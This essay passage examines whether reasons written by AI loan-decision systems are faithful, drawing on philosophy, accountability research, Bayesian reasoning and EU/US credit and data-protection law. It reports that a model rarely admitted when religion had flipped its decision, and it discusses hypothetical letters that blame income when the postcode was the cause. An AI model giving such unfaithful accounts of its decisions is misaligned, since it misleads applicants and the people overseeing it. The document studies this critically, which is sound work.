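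The sentence has to be accurate, though. Baum and colleagues specify that a reason explanation refers to information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and they rule out confabulations. If the system's output gives April's lack of experience as the reason when the real factor was her race, Herbert will believe that he has resolved the disagreement. He will be no more able to recognize that he is discriminating than if he had read nothing, and probably less able, since he might have stayed suspicious without an explanation. Their argument therefore supports giving him faithful reasons, but not a requirement to supply reasons of unknown accuracy.

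They don't claim that such reasons are always necessary, either. They accept full automation in some cases where little is at stake or there is no time to hand over to a person. They also leave open whether strict liability could provide legal accountability where nobody is morally responsible.

### Accuracy, and reasons for the whole system

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that carefully testing how accurately a system performs protects patients better than requiring someone to explain how it works. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did.

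London's argument fits diagnosis well, since doctors can often find out later who had the disease, and nearly everyone agrees on the goal. It fits lending less well, because a lender never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. Accuracy also doesn't answer a complaint of religious discrimination, since a system might predict repayment very well partly by using religion. But London does give a good reason to doubt that accountability always requires an explanation, because a hospital can answer for how it tested a system even if it can't explain any of the system's diagnoses.

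Pamuk would still demand reasons, but from the people who run the system. Somebody chose what the system should optimise, which errors to tolerate and who would bear them. She argues that officials should defend those choices publicly, using values that citizens can debate, and calls this a system-level justification. She is writing about governments, and a private lender owes the public less, but a regulator could still ask the lender to defend a policy that avoids one default by turning away, say, four people who would have repaid.

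As part of her case, she criticizes explanations of what individuals need to change. If a screening algorithm flagged a child as at risk, the parents might learn that they need to move house or stop drinking. With so much at stake, they would have little choice but to comply, whether or not the advice made sense to them. The explanation would give them some power to change the outcome, but it would also give the state power over how they live.

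One of her cases is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades in 2020, after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. The algorithm did not use machine learning. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. An explanation of one student's grade would not have revealed this pattern. Pamuk holds that the algorithm broke no law, and that the public could trace the unfairness to its designers because the government explained its choices, including its aim of limiting grade inflation. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. It is hard to tell how much the official explanations contributed to this, since students could see their own grades and compare them.

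Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released much of the data on its tool for screening reports of child mistreatment, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased, and Pamuk objects that officials never publicly defended the trade-offs behind it.

A system-level justification wouldn't help our applicant find a payroll error in her file, but it could explain what the lender was trying to achieve and why it thought the disadvantage to Hillside acceptable. A paired test can establish that the system favours Riverside, but not the lender's reasons. Internal memos might reveal some of the lender's aims, but a defence of those aims has to come from the people who chose them. The case for stated reasons is therefore much stronger for the lender's managers than for its model.

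### Reasons as commitments and as grounds for appeal

In the arguments so far, a stated reason matters mostly as evidence of what led to the decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) argues that giving a reason also creates a commitment, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. "Her income is too irregular" applies to everyone whose income is as irregular as hers, so a lender that gives this reason commits itself, at least provisionally, to treating those people the same way. To depart from that commitment, it has to point to a relevant difference.

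A stated reason commits the lender even if it is unfaithful, much as a promise binds someone who made it insincerely. If the lender rejects an applicant for variable pay and then approves a man whose pay varies just as much, the applicant can complain of inconsistency without proving how the model reached its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 is open to this complaint in the loan experiment, where it treated the same debt ratio as disqualifying in one application but acceptable in the matching one.

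But the model does not keep the commitment by itself. A loan officer may remember the reason she gave an earlier applicant, but the model reads each file afresh, so one applicant's letter has no effect on the next decision unless the lender turns its reason into an instruction or compares the results. If the stated reason was not what drove the refusal, the system will keep responding to whatever did, and the lender is likely to break its commitment repeatedly. The lender can also explain away the inconsistency, because a fluent model can find some difference between almost any two applicants.

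Vague wording makes this easier. Schauer's later book, *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), points out that a judge required by statute to serve "the best interests of the child" has to look beyond those words in virtually every contested case. "Too irregular" is similarly vague. If the letter had said that her pay varied by more than 30% in five of the past twelve months, the lender would have committed itself to something other applicants could check.

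Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from the claim that people need to be able to look after their own interests within the institutions they depend on, such as employers and welfare offices. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. It involves knowing the rules well enough to plan around them and being able to contest a decision that misapplied them.

An unfaithful reason can still help someone contest a decision if the decision-maker is held to it. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income is unstable, and she proves that her pay is steady. If the lender must then withdraw the refusal, the stated reason has given her an effective appeal, even if it had nothing to do with the original decision. A regulator could secure this by holding the lender to the reason it first gave. But if the lender can reassess her application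 and refuse it again because of her short credit history, disproving the first reason doesn't change the outcome.

An inaccurate explanation does more harm to an applicant's planning. After reading that her income is too irregular, she might give up freelance work for a salaried job and wait a year before applying again. If the system actually refused her because of her postcode, it will probably refuse her again, and she will have spent that year with no reason to make the complaint that might have succeeded.

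## What stated reasons add to learning from a choice

The lender can also learn from the refusal. Suppose the applicant complains, and an ombudsman finds that she could comfortably have afforded the loan. The lender now knows that its system made a mistake, but not what to change. One argument for stated reasons is that without them the lender can learn very little from a mistake like this, since many different rules could have produced the same refusal, and even a good rule sometimes leads to a bad decision.

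### What a result can teach

Both points hold for a single case. Suppose a loan file records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether her pay varies. The system might refuse everyone who shares a particular one of these facts with our applicant, or a particular pair. That makes 55 possible rules (10 single facts and 45 pairs), and her refusal fits all of them. An accurate stated reason would identify the right rule immediately. The lender could also work out the rule from more decisions. If the same rule leads the system to refuse a second applicant who matches the first on only four of the ten facts, just 10 rules remain. But real files contain far more than ten facts, some of which nearly always occur together, and a language model needn't follow a rule this simple.

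Results are also partly luck. If a lender approves borrowers who each have a 5% chance of defaulting, about one in twenty will default, even if every loan was a sound business decision. One default is therefore poor evidence against the lender's rule, but fifteen in a hundred such loans would be strong evidence that the lender had underestimated the risk.

Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* when an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. If the person judging the decision knows everything the decider knew, the outcome adds nothing, because the decider could not have used it. If the decider knew more than the judge does, a bad outcome is some sign that the decider ignored a warning. Over a series of similar decisions, people can also learn the odds from the outcomes.

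Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether people give outcomes more weight than this. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor performed heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successful decisions higher.

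The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In another experiment, participants predicted doctors' future competence and were told explicitly that the doctors who chose the operations never performed them. Outcomes still affected the predictions, even among participants who thought they shouldn't.

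In the final experiment, 111 students in Baron's class on decision making imagined that a classmate was choosing which deck of cards to draw from for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was sensible after a black card but less so after a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck had plenty of red. Yet the students tended to trust the classmate more after the less sensible switch. When the classmate had won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

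The original samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online, who each read only one version. Those who read that the operation had succeeded rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average, while those who read that it had failed rated it 0.45. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, so they may not have been violating their own standards. But the bias also appeared among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count.

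A lender with this bias might abandon a sound rule after one unlucky default, or keep a bad rule because the last few borrowers happened to repay. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. A stated reason gives a reviewer something to examine even when a policy has turned out well. Stated reasons may also reduce the bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who found that people judged decisions less by their outcomes if they first had to think about what the decision-makers intended.

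Baron and Hershey suggest reanalysing a bad result from the decider's viewpoint at the time. For that, a reviewer mainly needs to know what information the decider had, which the lender can get from the stored loan file without asking the system. The stated reason adds a claim about how the system used the file. Baron and Hershey also think outcomes deserve more weight when deciders have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A similar point applies to a model even without such a motive, because a lender that can't fully trust the system's reasons has to learn more from its results.

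### When the prospect of explaining improves the choice

A duty to explain might improve a decision before anyone reads the explanation, because the decider prepares for questions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested this by asking 325 people about four controversial policies, including capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, and only some of them knew that person's politics.

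People who didn't know their audience's politics thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, provided they hadn't yet taken a position. Those who knew their audience's politics moved their stated views closer to the audience's. People who had already committed to a position put most of their effort into defending it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that defending a position in this way makes people more extreme and rigid.

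In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research, which had found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. They asked when each happens. The audience also matters outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real agency staff. Making them accountable sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of the most accurate information.

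Much of this research compares process accountability, in which people have to justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, in which only the result counts. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe laboratory studies in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in failing projects and better at estimating probabilities. But they doubt that these benefits carry over to organisations. Participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody, whereas an employee with a manual can follow it even where it is wrong. The experiments may also have made process accountability feel more respectful, since people judged on their process typically expected an interview about their thinking, while some of those judged on outcomes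 were only offered a bonus for good results.

Most of the earlier experiments lasted a single session. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran theirs for ten months, in a tournament where 1,850 people forecast events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers gave everyone the same training and randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both equally. They then averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts, 0.5 for someone who always says 50%, and 2 for the worst possible forecasts.

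| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often readers changed their forecast after reading a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group judged on reasoning made the least accurate forecasts and fell further behind during the tournament, but it wrote the most persuasive reasons. Readers who changed their forecasts usually became more accurate, so persuasive reasons helped spread knowledge. But each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the reason. Readers who found this group's reasons more convincing therefore had no extra reason to trust them.

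Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, which scored people partly on things like how many links they included. A better version might have narrowed the gap. Forecasters also found out within months whether they had been right. A lender never finds this out about most of the people it refuses, so it can't rely on outcome accountability as much. The group judged on both process and outcomes came close to the best group on each measure, which suggests that a lender could ask its staff for reasons without ignoring their results.

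These experiments all studied people who expected an audience to judge them. They support making the lender's managers defend a credit policy before adopting it, preferably to someone whose views they can't guess. They are much weaker evidence about the model, because none of them tested whether expecting questions makes a language model read a file more carefully. If the model writes its verdict first, its reasons come too late to improve it.

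### The worth of one stated reason

In the case of the wrongful refusal, suppose the lender has narrowed the cause to two candidates, the applicant's irregular income and her postcode, and considers them equally likely. When income is the cause, the system names income 95% of the time and the postcode 5%. When the postcode is the cause, the system admits this 25% of the time and names income the other 75%. These rates are hypothetical, but 25% is twice the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in the loan experiment when religion had flipped its decision. In 200 such refusals, the expected numbers are:

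| | System names income | System names postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income was the cause | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Postcode was the cause | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The applicant's letter names income. Of the 170 letters that do so, 95 are right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that income was the cause is now

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.56.

The lender already put the chance that income was the cause at 50%, and the letter has hardly raised it. The system correctly names income in 95% of the cases where income is to blame, but it also names income in many cases where the postcode is to blame. Suppose there were 100 cases of each kind and the system admitted to using the postcode 90% of the time. Only 10 postcode cases would then produce a letter about income, so a letter naming income would be right 95 times in 105, or about 90% of the time, even though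 the system's accuracy in the income cases had not changed.

The lender would have learned much more if the letter had named the postcode. Even at the 25% admission rate, 25 of the 30 letters that name the postcode are right, or 83%. So even if a system leaves out the postcode in three of every four cases where it was the cause, a letter that names it can still be good evidence. A statement's value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears when it is true than when it is false. The system names the postcode five times as often when the postcode is the cause as when it isn't, but it names income only about 1.3 times as often when income is the cause.

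For this reason, an admission can be good evidence where silence is weak evidence, but only because false admissions are rare. If the system also named the postcode in 25% of the cases where income was the cause, a letter naming it would be no evidence that the postcode was the cause. The strength of the conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If the lender had first given the postcode only a 10% chance of being the cause, an admission would have raised that to 36%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to settle the matter.

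Omissions in several letters can together be stronger evidence than an omission in one. Suppose ten wrongful refusals all had the same cause, which is equally likely to be income or the postcode, and all ten letters name income. If the system's errors were independent, the probability that income was the cause would rise to 91%. But the errors probably aren't independent. A model that leaves out the postcode in one letter may do so in the next for the same reason, perhaps because its training favoured letters that discuss income. If one letter's contents determined the contents of all the others, ten letters would provide no more evidence than one.

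### Repairing the wrong rule

A lender that knew these rates would do no worse, on average, for reading the letter, because it could give the stated reason the little weight it deserves. The harm comes from taking the reason at face value. Suppose the lender reads that income was the problem and relaxes its rule on irregular pay. If the postcode was the real cause, as it is in 75 of the 170 cases, the lender has weakened a rule that wasn't at fault. It may now approve people whose pay is too unsteady for the repayments, while its system keeps refusing people from Hillside. Its files will also show that the fault was fixed, so nobody will have much reason to look again.

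If the lender always repaired whatever the letter named, it would choose the right repair in 120 of the 200 cases (95 plus 25), compared with about 100 if it tossed a coin. The letter therefore has some value even when the lender uses it this crudely. But a manager who has a plausible reason may change the credit policy without first running a test, which she would probably run if she knew she was guessing.

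Wrong letters can also mislead managers who use them to set priorities. In the example, income and the postcode each caused half of the wrongful refusals, but 85% of the letters name income. A manager who counted letters would conclude that income was nearly six times as big a problem as the postcode. She could correct the count if she knew the system's error rates. If the postcode caused a share *q* of the refusals, the share of letters naming it should be 0.25*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*). Setting this equal to the observed 15% gives *q* = 0.5, the true figure. But to learn the error rates, she would have to test the system on cases where she already knew the cause. And even with the corrected count, she still wouldn't know which of the letters about income were wrong.

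Defenders of stated reasons can reply that the lender may learn something from a reason even if it did not influence the refusal. A reason can expose a bad standard. Suppose the reason given in the letter is that the applicant's income is irregular because she had two months without pay, and the lender realises that its policy penalises maternity leave. That part of the policy needs changing whatever caused this refusal. A reason can also reveal a missing or mistaken fact, such as the payroll company's error.

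This reply is correct, because the lender can check the standard and the fact even if the letter isn't faithful. But the lender will only discover problems with the grounds its system mentions. If the letters discuss income and never postcodes, the lender could improve its income rules for years without anyone thinking to compare Hillside with Riverside. The lender should change the maternity leave rule because the rule is bad, but it will still need to find out why its system refused the applicant.

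## What the law requires of reasons for automated decisions

A lender may need to find out why its system refused an applicant in order to repair the system, and often also to comply with the law. Both the European Union and the United States require lenders to explain refusals. Legislators wrote most of these rules with points-based scorecards or human officials in mind, so applying them to an explanation written by a model takes some interpretation. The rules also differ on whether the stated reason must be the one that led to the decision.

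| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | How specific | Must it be the actual reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | The organisation that controls the data, to the person concerned, on request | The procedure and principles, in plain language | Yes |
| AI Act, EU | The organisation that uses a high-risk system, to the person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Implied at most |
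| Consumer Credit Directive, EU | The lender, to the borrower, on request | The assessment, and the logic and effects of the automated processing | Implied at most |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US | The lender, to the applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes |
| Administrative law, US | A federal agency, to a reviewing court | Enough for the court to review the decision | Courts usually take the stated reason as given, but can reject a contrived one |

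### What a European lender must explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. It may not base the decision on religion or other sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

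To contest an automated decision, a person needs to know something about how the system reached it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person has a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result it produced in their case.

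The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, and an Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The agency added nothing, so she went back to court to have the ruling enforced.

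The second court noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the agency's actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. It therefore asked the Court of Justice whether she was entitled to enough information to check that the decision had been based on what the agency told her. It pointed out that otherwise any company could give incorrect information and the right would be useless. An expert had told the court that, for a proper check, CK would need the data the agency had used, its formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

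The Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The agency must give an explanation even if its system is complex. If its actual result differed from the one it had disclosed, it must also explain the difference.

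So the explanation must be true, but the Court didn't say that it must contain enough for CK to verify it herself. If a company claims that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore check the explanation even if the person can't. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

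The Court also said it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Our lender could rerun the applicant's file with her monthly pay evened out and tell her the result. This explanation describes how the system behaves and doesn't rely on the system's own words, so the lender can check it before sending the letter.

The Court's standard is harder to apply to a language model than to a conventional credit agency's scoring formula. The agency's staff can usually consult the formula to see which principles they applied, but nobody at our lender can read principles off a language model's weights. It is unsettled how much testing a court would accept as a substitute, but documented results from running the model on altered files seem a much safer basis for an explanation than a sentence the model wrote when asked.

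These duties apply only to decisions that software makes alone, which gives lenders an incentive to avoid them by having a clerk approve each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the duties when the score comes from an outside agency, as it did in that case, and probably also when a clerk confirms whatever the lender's own model recommends.

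### The AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. It applies when a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone whose application was refused with a clerk's approval could therefore ask how much the clerk relied on the model.

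The right covers most of the systems that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness (except those for detecting fraud) and systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits.

Article 86 doesn't explicitly require an accurate explanation, but it is hard to see how a lender could explain the main elements of a decision by naming something that played no part in it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation also applies to the AI Act. If so, the words "actually applied" would cover explanations under Article 86 too. BEUC also wants the EU to issue guidelines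 on what makes an explanation meaningful, which suggests that lenders can't yet be sure what Article 86 requires.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus neither amends Article 86 nor postpones it by name, so formally it has applied since August.

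A lender can reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. It can also rely on the Act's transitional rules. For a system already in use before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Any system refusing loans in December 2026 will have been in use before the Chapter III date. Read literally, these rules would let a private lender keep an unchanged system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

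An applicant could answer that anyone can read the list in Annex III, regardless of when the classification rule starts to apply, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to postpone her right. The lender probably has the better argument on the wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists nothing for December 2026 that would settle the question. The rules that start to apply that month concern intimate images, child sexual abuse material and the marking of synthetic content.

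Borrowers may get more from the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review a refusal. These rights apply even if a person took part in the decision. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The dispute about when that right starts may therefore not matter much for ordinary consumer loans.

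### What developers must report

A lender's explanation depends partly on what the model's developer lets the lender read, and the rules require much less of developers. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it must send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, by the time they put the model on the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report must describe the model's evaluations and safeguards and include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

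The code appears to cover reasoning that has become harder to read. Its safety chapter requires reporting of information that helps to judge whether safeguards work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to humans, but it does not require the reasoning to stay readable. The report goes to the AI Office, which is concerned with large-scale risk under this chapter, so neither our lender nor its applicant would learn from it whether the reason in her letter was true.

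### The American duty to give the principal reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state its reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

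Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a lender must also "disclose the actual reasons for denial", as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus, even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to her creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, so the stated reason can be correct but quite unhelpful.

For a scorecard, one method the commentary accepts for finding the actual reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and our applicant scores 70. She gets 12 points for stable income, where people who just passed average 30, and is no more than 6 points below their average on any other factor. Income stability is then a principal reason for the refusal. The lender calculates this from the same numbers that produced the decision,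 and anyone with access to the scorecard can repeat the calculation.

When a loan officer decides by judgement rather than by scorecard, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors in the file that the officer actually reviewed. Neither rule fits a language model well. The model assigns no points for the lender to compare, and showing that it processed the bank statements doesn't show that they affected the verdict. The lender could approximate the scorecard method by changing one factor at a time and running the file again, but the commentary doesn't say whether that would be enough.

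The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the Act against many lenders, tried to remove some of the doubt with two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said that lenders must give specific reasons for their decisions even when they use black-box models that make those reasons hard to identify. The second circular dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), a legal blog article, quotes the bureau as saying that lenders may not rely on the checklist when its entries don't accurately or specifically identify their reasons.

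The sample form includes "temporary or irregular employment", which is close to the reason in our applicant's letter. Such a phrase is often specific enough, but the Act also requires it to state what led to the refusal.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, a notice to lenders, quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Lenders that use AI have lost some explicit guidance and may face less pressure from the bureau. But the withdrawal doesn't change lenders' duty, because Congress created it in the Act. Regulation B still requires them to give specific principal reasons, even when nobody understands the model.

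### How courts treat an agency's reasons

If a US federal agency ran the hardship loan scheme, its refusals would come under administrative law, where courts have had much longer to consider stated reasons that may not be the real ones.

The basic rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), is that an agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. A company's managers had bought its shares while it was being reorganised, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the reorganisation only on terms that denied them the profit. The commission relied on what it took to be established court rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court thought those rules didn't forbid the purchases. The commission's lawyers offered a better argument based on its experience of regulating companies, but the Court refused to consider it because the commission had not made its decision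 on that ground.

In the loan scheme, this rule would stop the agency from refusing the applicant over irregular income and then telling the court that her credit history was also too short. She would have a definite reason to challenge, but she might still not get the loan. In the Chenery case, the commission reconsidered, reached the same result with its own reasoning, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

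*Chenery* determines which reasons a court will judge but does not address whether they are sincere. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) limits how far courts may inquire into sincerity. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for livestock traders in Kansas City, and a lower court let the traders' lawyers question him about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said the questioning should not have been allowed, comparing him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a decision. Later cases allow such questions only on strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

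An agency might cite *Morgan* to keep its model from being tested, but the analogy is weak. The rule, which the Court applied to a cabinet minister, protects officials from interrogation and keeps courts from taking over their work. Running a file through software again with a different postcode doesn't involve questioning officials or taking over their work.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the evidence of a false reason was strong enough to overcome the usual deference. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had begun looking for a way to add the question soon after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His staff then went from agency to agency looking for one that would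 request the question. The Justice Department eventually did, in a letter that drew heavily on the staff's suggestions. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed to have been contrived, and sent the decision back.

The Court also held that the evidence before Ross was enough to support adding the question. His decision still failed because the reason he gave was not the real one. The applicant's letter would have the same fault if her postcode led to the refusal. The Court distinguished this from an incomplete account. Officials often have political or other motives that they don't mention, and an additional, unstated motive doesn't by itself invalidate a decision.

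The evidence against the government's explanation in the census case came mostly from internal documents. The government had added more than 12,000 pages of them to the record, and many were written before anyone settled on the official reason. An automated refusal may leave nothing comparable. The agency would have a file, a decision and a letter, perhaps all produced within a minute, and an inaccurate letter could be consistent with the rest of the record. The inaccuracy also might not be deliberate. The Court described a mismatch between the decision and the explanation, which could cover an honest mistake, but it stressed how unusual the case was. A court might hesitate to apply the ruling to officials who simply believed what their software wrote.

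### If the sentence in the letter is false

None of the rules forbids the private lender to let a model draft the letter. "Your income is too irregular" would probably be specific enough in the United States. In the EU it seems not detailed enough, because the applicant has to guess which data the system used and how. A model could easily write a longer explanation, but that explanation could still be false, and both the GDPR and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require it to be true.

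If a lender refuses an applicant solely because of her postcode but its letter cites only her income, the letter breaks both American and EU law, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If income and postcode both contributed, the answer depends more on which law applies. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender can't leave out a principal reason, so the letter would break the American rule if the postcode had mattered as much as income. The Court of Justice requires relevant information in a concise form, which gives European lenders more room to omit minor factors, though probably not one that could have changed the result. If the real factor was her religion, the problem is more serious than an inaccurate letter, because both laws restrict or forbid using religion in the decision.

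The lender must explain the decision, as the creditor under American law, the deployer under the AI Act, and the controller under the GDPR for the processing it directs. In CK's case the duty to explain fell on the credit agency, which had produced the score, so an outside company that supplies an assessment may owe an explanation of its own. The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no such duty to the applicant. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, won't help someone refused a loan either, because they only compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data.

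In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a false statement about company policy, which is far easier to disprove than a false statement about why a system refused someone.

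Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating rights such as the one in Article 15. People can also claim compensation for damage, unless the company proves that it was in no way responsible. An American credit applicant can sue for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. She doesn't have to show that the lender lied, but someone has to show that the stated reason was wrong, and at first her only evidence is the lender's letter.

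Regulation B also gives the lender a defence if the false reason was an inadvertent error, which includes mechanical, electronic and clerical errors. A lender might argue that a false reason generated by a model is an electronic error. Even if a court agreed, the lender would still have to show that it had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. That would be difficult if it had never checked the reasons in its letters against the factors that change its system's decisions.

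## What makes a stated reason faithful, and how this is tested

A lender that wants to check the reasons in its letters has to decide what it is checking for. Later work often starts from a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). As Zaman and Srivastava (2025) summarise it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, an explanation is faithful if it aligns with the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is a separate matter, because it depends on the reader. A letter can have either quality without the other:

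| | Convincing to the applicant | Unconvincing to her |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The system refused her because her pay varies, and the letter says so | The system refused her because her bank statements list the newest payment first, and the letter says so |
| Unfaithful | The system refused her because of her postcode, and the letter blames her varying pay | The system refused her because of her postcode, and the letter blames her star sign |

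A manager who judged these letters by how sensible they sound would keep both on the left, although one is false, and reject both on the right, although one is true.

A letter can also be accurate but incomplete, for example if it mentions only pay when pay and postcode both contributed to the decision. An explanation is legible if a reader can follow it. A list of every multiplication in the model's forward pass would be complete, but nobody could follow it.

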